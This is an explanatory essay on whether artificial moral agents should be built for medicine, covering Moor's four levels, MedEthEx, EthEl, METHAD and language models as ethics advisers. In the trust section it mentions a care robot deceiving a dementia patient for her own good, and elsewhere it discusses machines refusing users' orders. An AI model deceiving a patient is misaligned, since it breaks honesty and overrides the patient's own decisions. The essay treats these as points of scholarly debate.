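# Should artificial moral agents be built for medicine? Justification, opacity and moral deskilling

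## What is an artificial moral agent?

An artificial moral agent (AMA) is a machine that works out what is morally right in a situation and acts on its answer without a person stepping in at that moment. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the mid-2000s about whether anyone should build such machines. The question arises naturally in medicine because doctors and nurses make moral decisions every day alongside technical ones, and they already work with many machines.

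Suppose a machine looks after an old man at home. One morning it brings him his tablets and he refuses them. He is lucid and knows what they are for. The machine could accept his refusal, come back in an hour, try to persuade him or call his nurse. In this example, which we will call the refusal case, each option strikes a different balance between his wishes and his health.

In the bed case, a person or machine must decide which of two patients gets a hospital's only free intensive-care bed. One patient is younger and more likely to survive, while the other arrived first and will almost certainly die without the bed.

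In the withdrawal case, a woman on a ventilator cannot speak and has left no instructions. Her doctors ask a computer system whether to continue treating her, and it gives a recommendation with some reasons. The system has no control over the ventilator, so any action is left to the doctors and the family.

The refusal and bed cases adapt examples from Formosa and Ryan's *Making Moral Machines* (2021), which defends AMAs. Which of the three machines is an AMA depends on the definition. Both sides use the one that two critics, van Wynsberghe and Robbins, give in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018). They define an AMA as a robot that reasons morally "without the direct real time input from a human user" and whose reasoning goes beyond decisions about safety and security.

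Engineers still design a machine that acts in "real time", and a hospital still chooses to switch it on, but no person supplies the judgement when the old man says no. As for "beyond safety", a home-care machine that never gives a double dose is safe, but that doesn't settle how it should respond to a refusal. On safety alone, he should take the tablet. The machine does what van Wynsberghe and Robbins would call moral reasoning only when it also considers his right to decide for himself.

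Their wording covers reasoning but not action, which Formosa and Ryan add. Borrowing three criteria from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, they require an AMA to take in information from its surroundings (interactivity), make ethical judgements on its own (autonomy), and act on those judgements in complex and unfamiliar situations (adaptability). The system in the withdrawal case may reason about the woman's interests without help, but it only reports, so it is not an AMA in this fuller sense.

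### Moor's four levels

The usual account of how much ethics a machine needs inside it comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who sorted machines into four kinds. His *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) gives the most readable version, and Formosa and Ryan number the kinds as levels.

1. An *ethical impact agent* is any machine whose operation has good or bad consequences for people, intended or not. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A ward clock that nurses use to time doses is a medical one.
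2. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, typically as safety features. Moor points to the cash machine that has to hand out the right amount of money. In a hospital, think of an infusion pump that will not exceed a maximum dose. The pump contains no representation of harm or of the patient. It has a limit, and the limit protects people.
3. An *explicit ethical agent* identifies ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, judges what to do, and works out a resolution when principles conflict. A home-care machine would qualify if it weighed the harm of a missed dose against the old man's right to refuse, and then dropped the matter or rang the nurse accordingly.
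4. A *full ethical agent* does all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things). The nurse who answers the phone is one.

Moor describes machines of the third kind as acting "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". Safe infusion pumps are uncontroversial; the dispute is about whether to build machines of this third kind. Formosa and Ryan read van Wynsberghe and Robbins as holding that engineers should stop at Level 2. Moor thought that would be settling for too little.

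The line between Levels 2 and 3 is less firm than the numbering suggests. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) conceded that the difference may sometimes be one of degree, and he allowed that an explicit agent might only act "as if" it had general principles. Suppose two hospitals automate the bed case. At one, a committee has decided that the patient with the better survival score gets the bed, and the program compares the two scores. At the other, the program is given the aim of saving as many years of life as possible, estimates how well each choice would serve that aim, and picks the better one. The two programs might choose the same patient every time. Yet the first looks implicit and the second explicit because they reach their choices differently, at least by the standard of Formosa and Ryan, who are willing to count a driverless car as a (very crude)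 Level 3 machine if it swerves towards the fewer pedestrians because that maximises happiness.

Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, object that Moor never defined "agent", which leaves room to argue over whether even an autopilot is one. They contrast his scheme with a much stricter definition from the philosopher Kenneth Himma, who requires an agent to be capable of intentional mental states. Under Himma's definition, a machine that lacks such states is not an agent, however well it handles the refusal case. Tolmeijer and colleagues avoid the problem by writing "ethical machine" instead. The dispute over AMAs uses "agent" in a weaker sense than Himma's, for any machine that acts without waiting for a person.

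Formosa and Ryan further divide Level 3 into *domain-specific* machines (3a), which handle the moral problems of one area, and *general-purpose* machines (3b), which can handle almost any moral problem, including kinds their designers never thought of. They treat these as the ends of a spectrum. A home-care machine that could deal only with refused tablets would sit near the 3a end and be useless in the bed case. A 3b machine could handle all three cases, and its behaviour would match that of a full ethical agent. Formosa and Ryan thought that simple 3a machines could already be built but that 3b machines were some way off. The distinction matters to their argument because an objection to a general-purpose moral machine may have little force against a domain-specific one.

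### Working among moral questions, advising on them, settling them

Moor's levels describe how a machine works internally, which doesn't determine what job people have given it. Conflating the two causes much confusion.

Many machines work in settings where moral questions arise but play no part in answering them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish *being in a morally charged situation* from *being delegated a moral role*, using the example of a therapy dog in a home for the elderly. The dog could hurt someone, so its handlers train it to be gentle and reliable, but no one expects it to reason about ethics. Similarly, patients' lives depend on the heart monitor in an intensive-care ward, but it has no moral questions to settle.

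A moral role is the task of settling a moral question. The home-care machine has one if it decides by itself how to respond to the refusal. So does a program that weighs up the two patients and assigns the bed. The number-comparing program may not have one, because the committee arguably settled the moral question before any patient arrived, and the program only does the arithmetic.

A moral adviser falls between these. It recommends an answer to a moral question, or points out considerations that people may have missed, and a person decides. The system in the withdrawal case is a moral adviser, and so was MedEthEx, an early program for dilemmas in medical ethics. Not every adviser in a hospital is a *moral* adviser. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins discuss Corti, software that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's speech and breathing whether there is a risk of heart attack.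 Corti's output concerns a medical fact, and the operator must still decide what to do about it, so Corti is closer to the heart monitor than to the system in the withdrawal case.

The literature is inconsistent about whether advisers count as artificial moral agents (AMAs). Moor includes ethical advisers among his robots. Formosa and Ryan list advisers among the "bots" they discuss, but exclude Corti from the AMAs because it only advises. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025), which tests how well language models support a person's moral deliberation, uses "AMA" to mean "artificial moral *assistants*", which are advisers. The important distinction is whether the system or a person makes the final decision.

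Doctors may have little control over a decision even when they have formal authority to make it. *Artificial intelligence as a moral agent*, a paper on regulation, describes clinicians who consult a language model and defer to its fluent answers, so that the model's apparent authority shapes the decision even under formal human oversight. If the doctors in the withdrawal case accept every recommendation without thinking, the advisory system comes close to making the decision. But its influence comes from the doctors' habits, which a hospital can try to change without changing the software.

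A machine can also have the ability to make a decision without having the role of making it. Moor remarks that a robot might be perfectly competent to choose someone's next meal, and that she would still justifiably want to choose it herself. So showing that a machine answers moral questions well would not, on its own, give anyone a reason to let it decide.

### Where language models fall

A large language model (LLM) is a system trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language; ChatGPT runs on one. An LLM asked about the withdrawal case can discuss what the woman might have wanted, what her chances are and how burdensome the treatment is. Used this way, it is a moral adviser. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models*, Neuman and Coleman (2025) note that current models already advise users on such matters. They found that models from eight companies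 made broadly similar judgements, with an emphasis on fairness and limiting harm.

If the same model is connected to the home-care machine, its output determines whether the machine leaves the old man alone or rings the nurse. The model then has a moral role, though nothing inside it has changed. *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) makes a fairly hopeful case for language models that act in the world in this way. Because they can handle moral concepts, a user can tell one to pursue its goal only if the downsides are reasonable, and to check back if unsure. Earlier software could not follow such an instruction.

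The role therefore depends on how the system is connected, but the level is much harder to establish, and the sources disagree about it. One can argue for Level 3 from Formosa and Ryan's own text, since they say that a neural network trained on ethical data and able to adjust to new situations is potentially an explicit ethical agent. An LLM even resembles the general-purpose machine they thought was distant, in that it can discuss a wide range of moral topics. *Moral Agency in Silico* (2024) adds an argument from responsiveness to reasons, which means adjusting behaviour in response to new information or new reasons to act. For example, an LLM can revise its recommendation if the doctors mention that the woman once told her sister she would never want to live on a ventilator.

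*Artificial intelligence as a moral agent* takes the opposite view and places most current AI at Level 2, because its good behaviour comes from hard-coded safety constraints rather than from deliberation about values. This describes a content filter well but an LLM rather badly, since an LLM learns most of its behaviour in training. The paper accepts that Moor's scheme works less well for systems that generate text.

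The question is hard to answer because, as Brophy (2025) explains in *Black Box Deployed*, philosophers wrote the older criteria for AMAs with transparent, rule-following programs in mind. In a program like MedEthEx, an inspector can trace a recommendation through the steps that led to it. An LLM spreads its processing over billions of numerical parameters, and its explanation may be a plausible story composed afterwards that doesn't match how it reached the answer. An inspector therefore can't apply the obvious test for an explicit ethical agent, which is to look inside for moral considerations and check whether they affect the 'agent's' decisions. Brophy describes systems as "simulating moral agency" and proposes to judge them by how they behave. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), even the milder term "moral competence" is contested for LLMs because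 in its strong sense it implies motivation and concern for others.

An LLM is probably an explicit ethical agent under Moor's looser "as if" wording. Nobody has shown whether it meets the stricter reading, which requires it to act *from* ethics. A hospital has less need than a philosopher to settle this, because it can find out who makes the final decisions in its own wards, while nobody can yet determine what a model represents.

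A different objection, from Keshet's (2026) *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, is that no LLM could be a moral agent, whatever its parameters contain. Keshet argues that moral responsibility requires an agent to make commitments and own its actions, which in turn requires thoughts that mean something to the thinker. He compares an LLM's outputs to a thermometer's reading, which means something only to the people who read it. An LLM computes probabilities for the next word and typically draws one from them. Running it twice may therefore give different answers, but Keshet argues that a random draw is not a choice. He extends the argument to "reasoning" models, which generate intermediate steps before they answer. If Keshet is right, LLMs cannot be full ethical agents, and responsibility for what they do stays with designers, deployers, users and institutions. The argument is less relevant to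 Level 3, which does not require a machine to own its actions.

The dispute over AMAs is about machines without consciousness. Formosa and Ryan set conscious machines aside because they do not seem imminent, and because philosophers disagree about whether a silicon-based machine could be conscious and whether moral responsibility or moral rights require consciousness. They add that most objections to AMAs apply equally to unconscious ones. Moor, more practically, wanted a target sophisticated enough to be interesting but not so sophisticated that it might never exist. He thought a machine could do ethics competently without consciousness, just as a chess program plays good chess without it. The comparison may not hold, since chess has agreed rules and a clear winner, but it shows why one can ask what a machine should do about the old man's tablets without first settling whether the machine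 is conscious.

### How the dispute developed

The phrase "machine ethics" first appeared in 1987, in an article by Mitchell Waldrop, but the field dates from 2005, when AAAI, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, held a symposium on it. The papers included a proposal for a "Utilibot", a mobile robot run on utilitarian principles. In the summer of 2006, a single issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* carried both Moor's four kinds of agent and an early case for building moral machines. In the second of these, *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit argued that increasingly autonomous systems would need "ethical subroutines". In *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson (2007) justified the field partly on the grounds that machines' behaviour already had ethical ramifications, and cited South Korea's plan to put a robot in every home by 2010. They also built MedEthEx and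 EthEl, a system for medication reminders, and edited a volume on machine ethics in 2011.

Some early sceptics wanted responsibility to stay with humans, and others doubted that anyone could agree on which ethical theory to program. In February 2018, van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued that every reason machine ethicists had given for building AMAs fails, and called for a moratorium on selling them. Their article reached print in 2019, so later authors often give that year. Replies began in 2019, and Formosa and Ryan's, which they describe as the first comprehensive one, followed in 2021. Researchers were designing ethical machines while the debate continued, and by 2020 Tolmeijer and colleagues could list 48 that had been built or described in enough detail to build.

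ChatGPT gave the public easy access to LLMs from late 2022, and asking a machine for moral advice became ordinary. Scientific American, in *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, reported that the models appeared to give reasonable answers to moral quandaries. The academic debate did not shift in favour of AMAs as a result. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), reviewed ten papers from 2017 to 2024 and found that only Formosa and Ryan's openly favoured developing them. Two papers argued against, and seven took no side. The tally is rough because a single reviewer chose the papers, largely by following citations.

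## How have moral machines for medicine been built?

Engineers have three broad ways of putting ethics into a machine, a division that Tolmeijer and colleagues trace to a 2005 paper by Allen and others. In a *top-down* design, they write a program that applies a moral theory or a set of rules. For the refusal case, one rule might be that an adult who understands what a tablet is for may turn it down. In a *bottom-up* design, they supply examples of good decisions and the program finds the pattern, without anyone stating a rule. In a *hybrid* design, people choose the considerations that matter, such as harm and the patient's wishes, and the program learns from examples how much weight to give each.

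Rules are easy to inspect, but the factors in a clinical case interact, so covering every combination takes a very long list of rules. A system that learns from examples doesn't need such a list, but it is harder to understand. Anderson and Anderson describe a neural network that the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained on cases of killing and letting die. It gave plausible answers to cases it had not seen, but Guarini still concluded that principles were needed, because an agent without them has no good way to question and revise what it has learned from examples. The best-known medical systems combine the two approaches, and the first is small enough to work through by hand.

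### MedEthEx: a rule from four cases

Anderson and Anderson's MedEthEx (2006) handles a single dilemma, in which a competent adult patient has refused the treatment a health worker recommended. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The program starts from three duties in Beauchamp and Childress's standard textbook, *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*: respect for autonomy (the patient's right to decide), nonmaleficence (not harming the patient) and beneficence (promoting the patient's welfare). Each is a *prima facie* duty, meaning it holds unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. The Andersons wanted the program to learn a procedure for working out which duty is weightier in a given case, which the textbook doesn't supply.

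They code a case by scoring each action on each duty, from −2 (a severe violation) to +2 (full satisfaction). Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would very probably save his life, and he does so out of an irrational fear of the drug. The Andersons count irrational fear, like pain or the effects of medication, as something that can make a decision less than fully autonomous. On their scale an ethicist might score the case as follows (the numbers are an illustration):

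| Duty | Try again | Accept the refusal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Beneficence | +2 | −2 | +4 |

The program subtracts the scores for accepting from the scores for trying again. Trying again scores two points lower on autonomy and four points higher on each of the other duties.

If the patient instead refuses because of a settled religious conviction, and understands that he will probably die, his decision is fully autonomous. Accepting it then scores +2 on the first duty, and the difference on that duty becomes −3. The other scores in the table stay the same. Most ethicists would say that the health worker should respect this refusal, so a rule that matches their verdicts has to let one extra point of autonomy outweigh a probable death. Adding up the differences would not do that, because the total still favours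 trying again by five points.

To find a better rule, the Andersons gave the program four cases with the correct action marked, and made four incorrect examples by swapping the actions in each case. The learning method, inductive logic programming, starts with the hypothesis that every action is better than every other. It then adds and tightens conditions until the hypothesis fits all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. Each condition sets a minimum difference between the actions on one or more duties.

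The resulting rule is that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate nonmaleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence. In the scores above, this means a difference of at least −2 on autonomy, together with at least +1 on nonmaleficence or at least +3 on beneficence. The frightened patient's case meets these conditions, so the worker should try again. The religious patient's case fails the first condition at −3, so the worker should accept his decision.

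On the Andersons' scale, this dilemma has only 18 possible cases (two grades of autonomy, three of harm and three of lost benefit would give that number). The program learned its rule from four of them, and the rule gave the correct answer in the other 14. That is a real success for so few examples, but it was easier than it sounds, because the 14 new cases are only different combinations of the same three scores.

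The Andersons took the answers they counted as correct from one book, Buchanan and Brock's *Deciding for Others* (1989), and assumed that bioethicists would agree. They present the rule as a discovery, implicit in ethicists' judgements but never before stated. They may be right, but an experienced nurse would probably find the rule familiar, apart from the exact threshold that the program adds.

A user of MedEthEx answers questions about the patient, and the program converts the answers into scores, weighs the considerations and gives its advice with a justification. The user still has to judge whether the patient's fear is irrational, or whether he has really understood his prognosis. Because of the threshold, a one-point mistake about autonomy reverses the advice in the example.

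### EthEl: from advice to action

With EthEl, Anderson and Anderson let a machine act on the rule from MedEthEx, in a problem much like the refusal case. EthEl reminds a patient to take medication and, if the patient disregards the reminders, decides when to notify an overseer, usually a doctor. Notifying the overseer corresponds to "try again" in MedEthEx.

The doctor first enters the time of the dose, the greatest harm that missing it could cause (none, some or considerable) and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The doctor also enters the greatest benefit of the drug and the number of hours before that benefit is lost. EthEl uses this information to raise the duty scores over time.

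Suppose the old man's tablet is due at noon, and missing it could cause considerable harm that would take eight hours to develop in full. If the score rises steadily, it reaches half its maximum at four o'clock. EthEl keeps comparing "notify" with "don't notify", and calls the doctor once the rule favours notifying. It will call sooner about a heart drug that becomes dangerous to miss within hours than about one the patient can safely miss for days. If the patient would suffer no harm and lose little benefit by missing a tablet, EthEl may never call anyone.

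EthEl is therefore an AMA, whereas MedEthEx only advises. The Andersons claim only that EthEl "minimally satisfies" Moor's idea of an explicit ethical agent within its narrow domain.

Their list of what the doctor enters covers harm, benefit and time, but not the patient's state of mind. This is surprising because the rule learned for MedEthEx depends on whether a refusal is fully autonomous. The old man in the refusal case is lucid, so a nurse who followed that rule would accept his decision. On those inputs alone, EthEl cannot distinguish him from a man who refuses because he is confused. But EthEl's most drastic action is to call a doctor, who can tell the difference. Whether the call respects the old man's autonomy depends on what the doctor does next.

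The Andersons later put the method into a robot. UConn Today's *The Ethical Robot* describes the robot, a toddler-sized Nao, which used a learned principle to decide when to give reminders and when to call an overseer. In *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018), the approach governs everything the robot does, both in simulation and on a physical machine. The robot can charge its battery, remind, warn, notify, engage with the patient or look for a task. It scores each action on seven duties, ranks the actions by the learned principle and performs the highest-ranked one. Warning a patient lowers the score for respect for autonomy by one point, and notifying an overseer lowers it by two. Charging is also scored, because the robot needs power to help anyone.

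GenEth, another program by the Andersons, generalises the learning step. Ethicists describe cases from a domain by listing features, such as harm or benefit, and the degree to which each action involves them. They mark the better action in each case, and the program infers a principle. The method works only where ethicists agree on the answers. The Andersons accept this limit. They hold that no machine's ethics can be more complete than accepted ethical theory, and they hoped that machines would rarely have to work in disputed areas. That hope is reasonable for reminders, but a hospital's ethics committee spends much of its time on cases where people disagree.

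Companion robots for older people now perform some of EthEl's tasks in ordinary homes. ElliQ, a tabletop device, can track a user's medications and notify a caregiver if the user feels unwell. Its designers also set fixed limits, so it cannot manage the user's money even if asked.

### METHAD: twenty questions and a network

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a system that advises on whether to carry out a medical intervention. Meier and colleagues wanted it to handle many kinds of dilemma. They pointed out that informed refusal is one of the easier problems in clinical ethics, since the law already protects a competent patient's right to refuse. METHAD also covers end-of-life care, abortion, consent in children and several other areas.

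A user enters up to twenty facts about the case. Some cover how the treatment is expected to affect the length and quality of the patient's life, how likely each effect is, and what would happen without treatment. A slider records whether the patient would rather have a longer life or a better one. Other facts cover the risks and the patient's willingness to take them. The rest cover the patient's age, capacity to decide, and any written instructions, including how well those instructions fit the present situation. If someone else must speak for the patient, the user also enters how well that person knows the patient's wishes.

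METHAD processes these facts with a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network in which every node stands for something a person can name. One node represents capacity to consent, another represents autonomy, and an output node represents the recommendation. Links between nodes can be positive or negative and have different strengths. More capacity raises the autonomy node, for instance, while a loss in quality of life lowers the nonmaleficence node. At each step, a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, multiplied by the strengths of the links:

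new value = *f*(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … )

Here each *a* is the value of an incoming node, each *w* is the strength of its link, and *f* is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The program repeats the calculation until the values settle. The output is a recommendation on a scale from strongly against the intervention (near 0) to strongly in favour of it (near 1).

For the top-down half of the design, ethicists on the team chose the nodes and decided which to connect. The team then used a genetic algorithm to learn the strength of each connection from examples. The algorithm starts with many random sets of strengths, keeps those that come closest to the known answers, combines them, and occasionally introduces a random change. The finished network has 21 nodes and 54 connections, so an ethicist can read all of it in an afternoon.

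In the withdrawal case, the doctors would enter that the woman lacks capacity and has no written directive, and how well her family knows what she would have wanted. If nobody knows, METHAD is designed to base its answer only on the benefits and harms of continuing. The bed case is outside its scope because METHAD considers one patient at a time and leaves out the principle of justice. Meier and colleagues omitted that principle because health systems differ on what a fair distribution is.

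#### How well it agreed with ethicists

The team took 69 cases from published collections. It rejected court judgments because they depend on more than ethics, and opinion surveys because they cannot include enough detail. Many of the collections included suggested answers. Where they did not, the team's ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide. The programmers also added variants of the cases with one fact changed, so that the algorithm could learn which facts affected the answer.

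They trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest, with three different splits and ten trained models for each split. Counting any output of 0.5 or more as approval, METHAD agreed with the expected answer in 92% of training cases and 75% of test cases. The test results varied a good deal by type of case:

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 92% |
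| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 75% |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 68% |
| Request for or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 27% |

The last row is weak evidence because it depends on three cases. The overall figure is also rough, since under the cut-off an output of 0.55 counts as agreement with an ethicist who was certain that treatment should go ahead. Still, METHAD could learn something general from a few dozen examples, which the study set out to test.

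During development, METHAD kept favouring treatment for competent patients who refused something highly beneficial, such as a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Its outputs for such cases were 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many training cases, a large benefit with few side effects had gone together with a recommendation to treat, and the algorithm had not learned that a patient's refusal can override these factors. The team could see the error because every ethicist knows the right answer to the transfusion case, and they reduced it by adding more cases in which the patient's autonomy is decisive. An equally large error in a less familiar type of case would be much harder to notice.

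#### Its designers' doubts

Meier and colleagues suggested using METHAD to teach students or to give families informal guidance in minor cases, and planned no unsupervised use in the foreseeable future. They thought it would need hundreds more cases. They also worried that its questions might not cover every relevant fact. Without a question about loss of quality of life, for example, the algorithm would have learned to recommend an extra year of excruciating pain. Although they had chosen the network for its transparency, they conceded that its workings would remain more opaque than a good discussion among skilled ethicists. They allowed that machines might one day replace human ethical judgement in some settings, such as an emergency that requires more moral decisions than people can make in time.

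Others doubted the choice of principles. Coin and Dubljević (2022), in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements*, compared METHAD with the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which judges a situation by the character of the person acting, the nature of the act and its results. Considering character brings in the person's motives, which METHAD's questions largely miss. If the woman's son asked the doctors to stop treatment and stood to inherit her house, METHAD would take account of how well he knows her wishes, but a human ethicist would also want to know why he was asking. Bioethics Today's *The Promises and Challenges for Ethical Carebots* proposes the Agent-Deed-Consequence model as a transparent guide for care robots.

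### Learning from good clinicians

In *Moral exemplars for the virtuous machine*, Hindocha and Badea (2021) suggest a more thoroughly bottom-up approach, in which a machine could learn from the behaviour of clinicians who serve as *moral exemplars*, without a list of principles. They draw on Aristotle, who held that people become good by practising good conduct until it is second nature, with wise people as their models. Medical students already learn partly in this way, by watching how a senior doctor breaks bad news or responds when a patient refuses treatment.

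Hindocha and Badea argue that imitating moral exemplars suits machine learning better than the main rival theories do, because the programmer doesn't have to state duties, as Kant's theory requires, or define and measure good outcomes, as utilitarianism requires. They also expect this approach to keep clinicians in work. A machine trained on today's exemplars could not replace them as the exemplar, because each new disease or treatment raises moral problems that its training did not cover, and people would have to show it how to handle them.

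This is a proposal, with no system or test results. Its weak point is the selection of the exemplars. Hindocha and Badea describe them as "those we consider to be good agents", which leaves open who "we" are. A hospital might choose its most senior doctors, but seniority is a poor guide to kindness. It might ask colleagues or patients to vote, but the two groups could easily pick different people. Any method of choosing already relies on a view of good conduct, which the machine was supposed to learn from the exemplars.

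Even a well-chosen exemplar would be hard to learn from. Suppose an admirable nurse accepts one patient's refusal and gently argues with the next. A record of her behaviour shows what she did each time, but it may not show the look on the second patient's face that made her respond differently. The record will also include her mistakes, which a program that only imitates her cannot distinguish from her good decisions.

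The systems that engineers have built face the same problem of choosing exemplars, though less visibly, and a critic can at least look up who the exemplars were. MedEthEx's were Buchanan and Brock, and METHAD's were the editors of some casebooks and the ethicists of one German institute.

### Language models as ethics advisers

LLMs learn from far more people, most of them anonymous. A developer first trains a model to predict text, and the model learns much of what people have written about consent, duty and harm. The developer then has people write good answers or choose the better of two, and adjusts the model to make answers like the ones they wrote or preferred more likely. Some developers also write a set of principles and train the model on answers that it has revised to fit them. The result is again a hybrid of rules and examples, but few of the examples come from clinical ethics,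 and most of the choices between answers were not about how to treat a patient.

When METHAD gave too little weight to refusals, its designers could inspect the links between its nodes and see how strongly autonomy affected the output. An LLM has no node labelled "autonomy", but a hospital that finds the same fault in one can instruct it to give priority to informed refusals, then test it on a range of cases to see whether the instruction worked. The hospital can also ask the model to explain its answer, though the explanation may not match how the model reached it.

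LLMs have a practical advantage because the doctors in the withdrawal case can describe the woman's situation, including the inheritance, in their own words and ask follow-up questions. *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (Meier, 2026) compares ChatGPT with METHAD, which Meier helped to build. Both approach medical dilemmas through Beauchamp and Childress's principles, but he finds that they differ considerably in the form of their inputs and outputs, how easily people can interpret them, and the kinds of mistake they make. He concludes that an ideal adviser would combine their characteristics.

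One way to do so would be to have an LLM read a description of the case and propose answers to METHAD's twenty questions. The doctors would correct the answers, METHAD would weigh them, and the LLM would put the result into ordinary language. The doctors could then see whether a disagreement came from a fact the LLM had misread or from the weight METHAD gave a fact. But this would bring back METHAD's main limitation, because the twenty answers would again leave out the son's motives.

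Clinicians without a purpose-built tool can already use a general chatbot to help with ethical decisions, whether or not their hospital has approved it. Relias Media's *Artificial Intelligence Soon Could Transform the Field of Clinical Ethics* describes a hypothetical clinician who is caught in a family conflict over life support and consults an AI tool instead of requesting an ethics consultation. Gavin Enck, a clinical ethicist quoted in the article, expects such programs to affect his field dramatically, both as decision aids and as a way to spot errors in ethicists' own judgement.

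### Predicting what a patient would want

Some systems that resemble moral advisers instead predict what a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, a systematic review, lists one of these, the Patient Preference Predictor, alongside METHAD. Such a predictor uses data about a population, which might show, for example, that most people of the woman's age and condition would not want to stay on a ventilator. Some bioethicists have proposed a personalised version that would learn from the patient's own messages and records.

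The forecast is a claim about the woman's preferences, and it can be factually wrong, since most people like her might want to stop while she would have wanted to carry on. Whether the doctors ought to follow those preferences is a separate question. In many legal systems, someone who decides on a patient's behalf must try to choose as the patient would have chosen, so an accurate forecast could be very useful to her family. They would still have to decide what to do if, say, she would have refused the ventilator but now has a good chance of a full recovery.

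METHAD is closer to a predictor than its purpose suggests, because it also makes forecasts, though about an ethics committee rather than the patient. Its training answers included the team's estimates of what ethics committees would decide, and Meier and colleagues say the goal is to replicate the recommendations such bodies typically issue. But doctors would treat METHAD's output as advice about what they should do, and a predictor's output as evidence about one of the things they should consider.

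A hospital could remove that difference by adopting a policy of always following the predictor's forecast. The predictor would work as before, but the hospital would have settled the moral question for every patient at once by deciding that a forecast preference is enough to act on.

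## Who owes a justification, and what would count as one?

A care-home manager whose nurses can already phone a doctor might fairly ask why she needs a machine like EthEl to decide when to call one.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins put that question to machine ethics as a whole. They examined the arguments in favour of AMAs, whereas earlier critics had mostly argued against AMAs directly. They say AMAs would raise hard questions for society, such as whether a machine is responsible for its actions or deserves legal protection, so the people who want AMAs should give good reasons for them. They find that the reasons given so far lack "both empirical and intuitive support", and they want their moratorium on sales to last until machine ethicists offer better ones.

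They announce six reasons but discuss seven. (Their abstract leaves out complexity, and their conclusion leaves out the prevention of harm.) The full list is:

1. *Inevitability.* Robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies, and will have to reason morally there.
2. *Preventing harm.* A robot that can reason morally will avoid hurting people.
3. *Complexity.* Engineers cannot foresee everything a complex robot will do, so it needs some moral competence of its own.
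4. *Public trust.* People will be readier to accept robots that have built-in ethics.
5. *Preventing misuse.* A moral robot can refuse an immoral order.
6. *Better judgement.* Robots could reason about ethics more consistently and impartially than people do.
7. *Understanding morality.* People will learn about ethics by trying to program it.

Trust, misuse and understanding give the least support to putting an AMA on a ward.

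### Trust, misuse and understanding

Some machine ethicists hoped that built-in ethics would calm public fears about robots. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a practice can be accepted without being acceptable, as with phones that track their owners. They add that people can rely on objects but not trust them. People feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise, but only disappointed when a kettle breaks. So they ask what machine ethicists want the public to trust. If it is the algorithm, its makers must open it to scrutiny. If it is the designers, they need a code of conduct, and if it is the development process, it needs standards and certificates like those for fair-trade goods. None of these measures requires the machine to reason about ethics.

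Formosa and Ryan think that people can trust machines, but that moral reasoning could make them trust a machine more or less. The home-care machine might be harder to predict if it weighed considerations instead of following a fixed limit, but the old man might trust it more if he understood that it gave great weight to his wishes. They also point out that a care robot might deceive a patient with dementia for her own good, to get her to take her medicine, which would make it less trustworthy. They conclude that trust is not an argument for or against AMAs in general. That seems right, because a hospital should want patients to trust a machine only if it deserves their trust, and evidence that it does would already be a reason to use it.

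The film *Robot & Frank* (2012) is used to illustrate the misuse argument. In it, a retired burglar persuades his robot to help him return to crime, which a moral robot would presumably have refused to do. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that a machine that refuses orders restricts people's freedom, and that it is often unclear which orders are wrong. They imagine a woman who has had a few drinks and needs to drive away from a violent partner, but whose car won't start because it has a breath-test lock. They also imagine an elderly person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine.

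Formosa and Ryan argue that the first example supports building AMAs, because the lock cannot consider the woman's danger and an AMA might. They think a human relative should usually fetch the wine, out of respect for the drinker's choice, and that a robot could reach the same answer.

They are right that a fixed lock cannot make exceptions. But a machine that makes exceptions for good reasons can be given false ones, and a drunk driver could falsely tell his car that he was fleeing. A hospital's drug cabinet raises the same problem. If it opens only for a prescription, it will sometimes keep morphine from a patient in agony, but letting it open for a good enough story as well would sometimes give morphine to a thief. A hospital can solve most of this problem by letting staff override the lock and checking the record afterwards, which leaves the judgement to a nurse who can see the patient.

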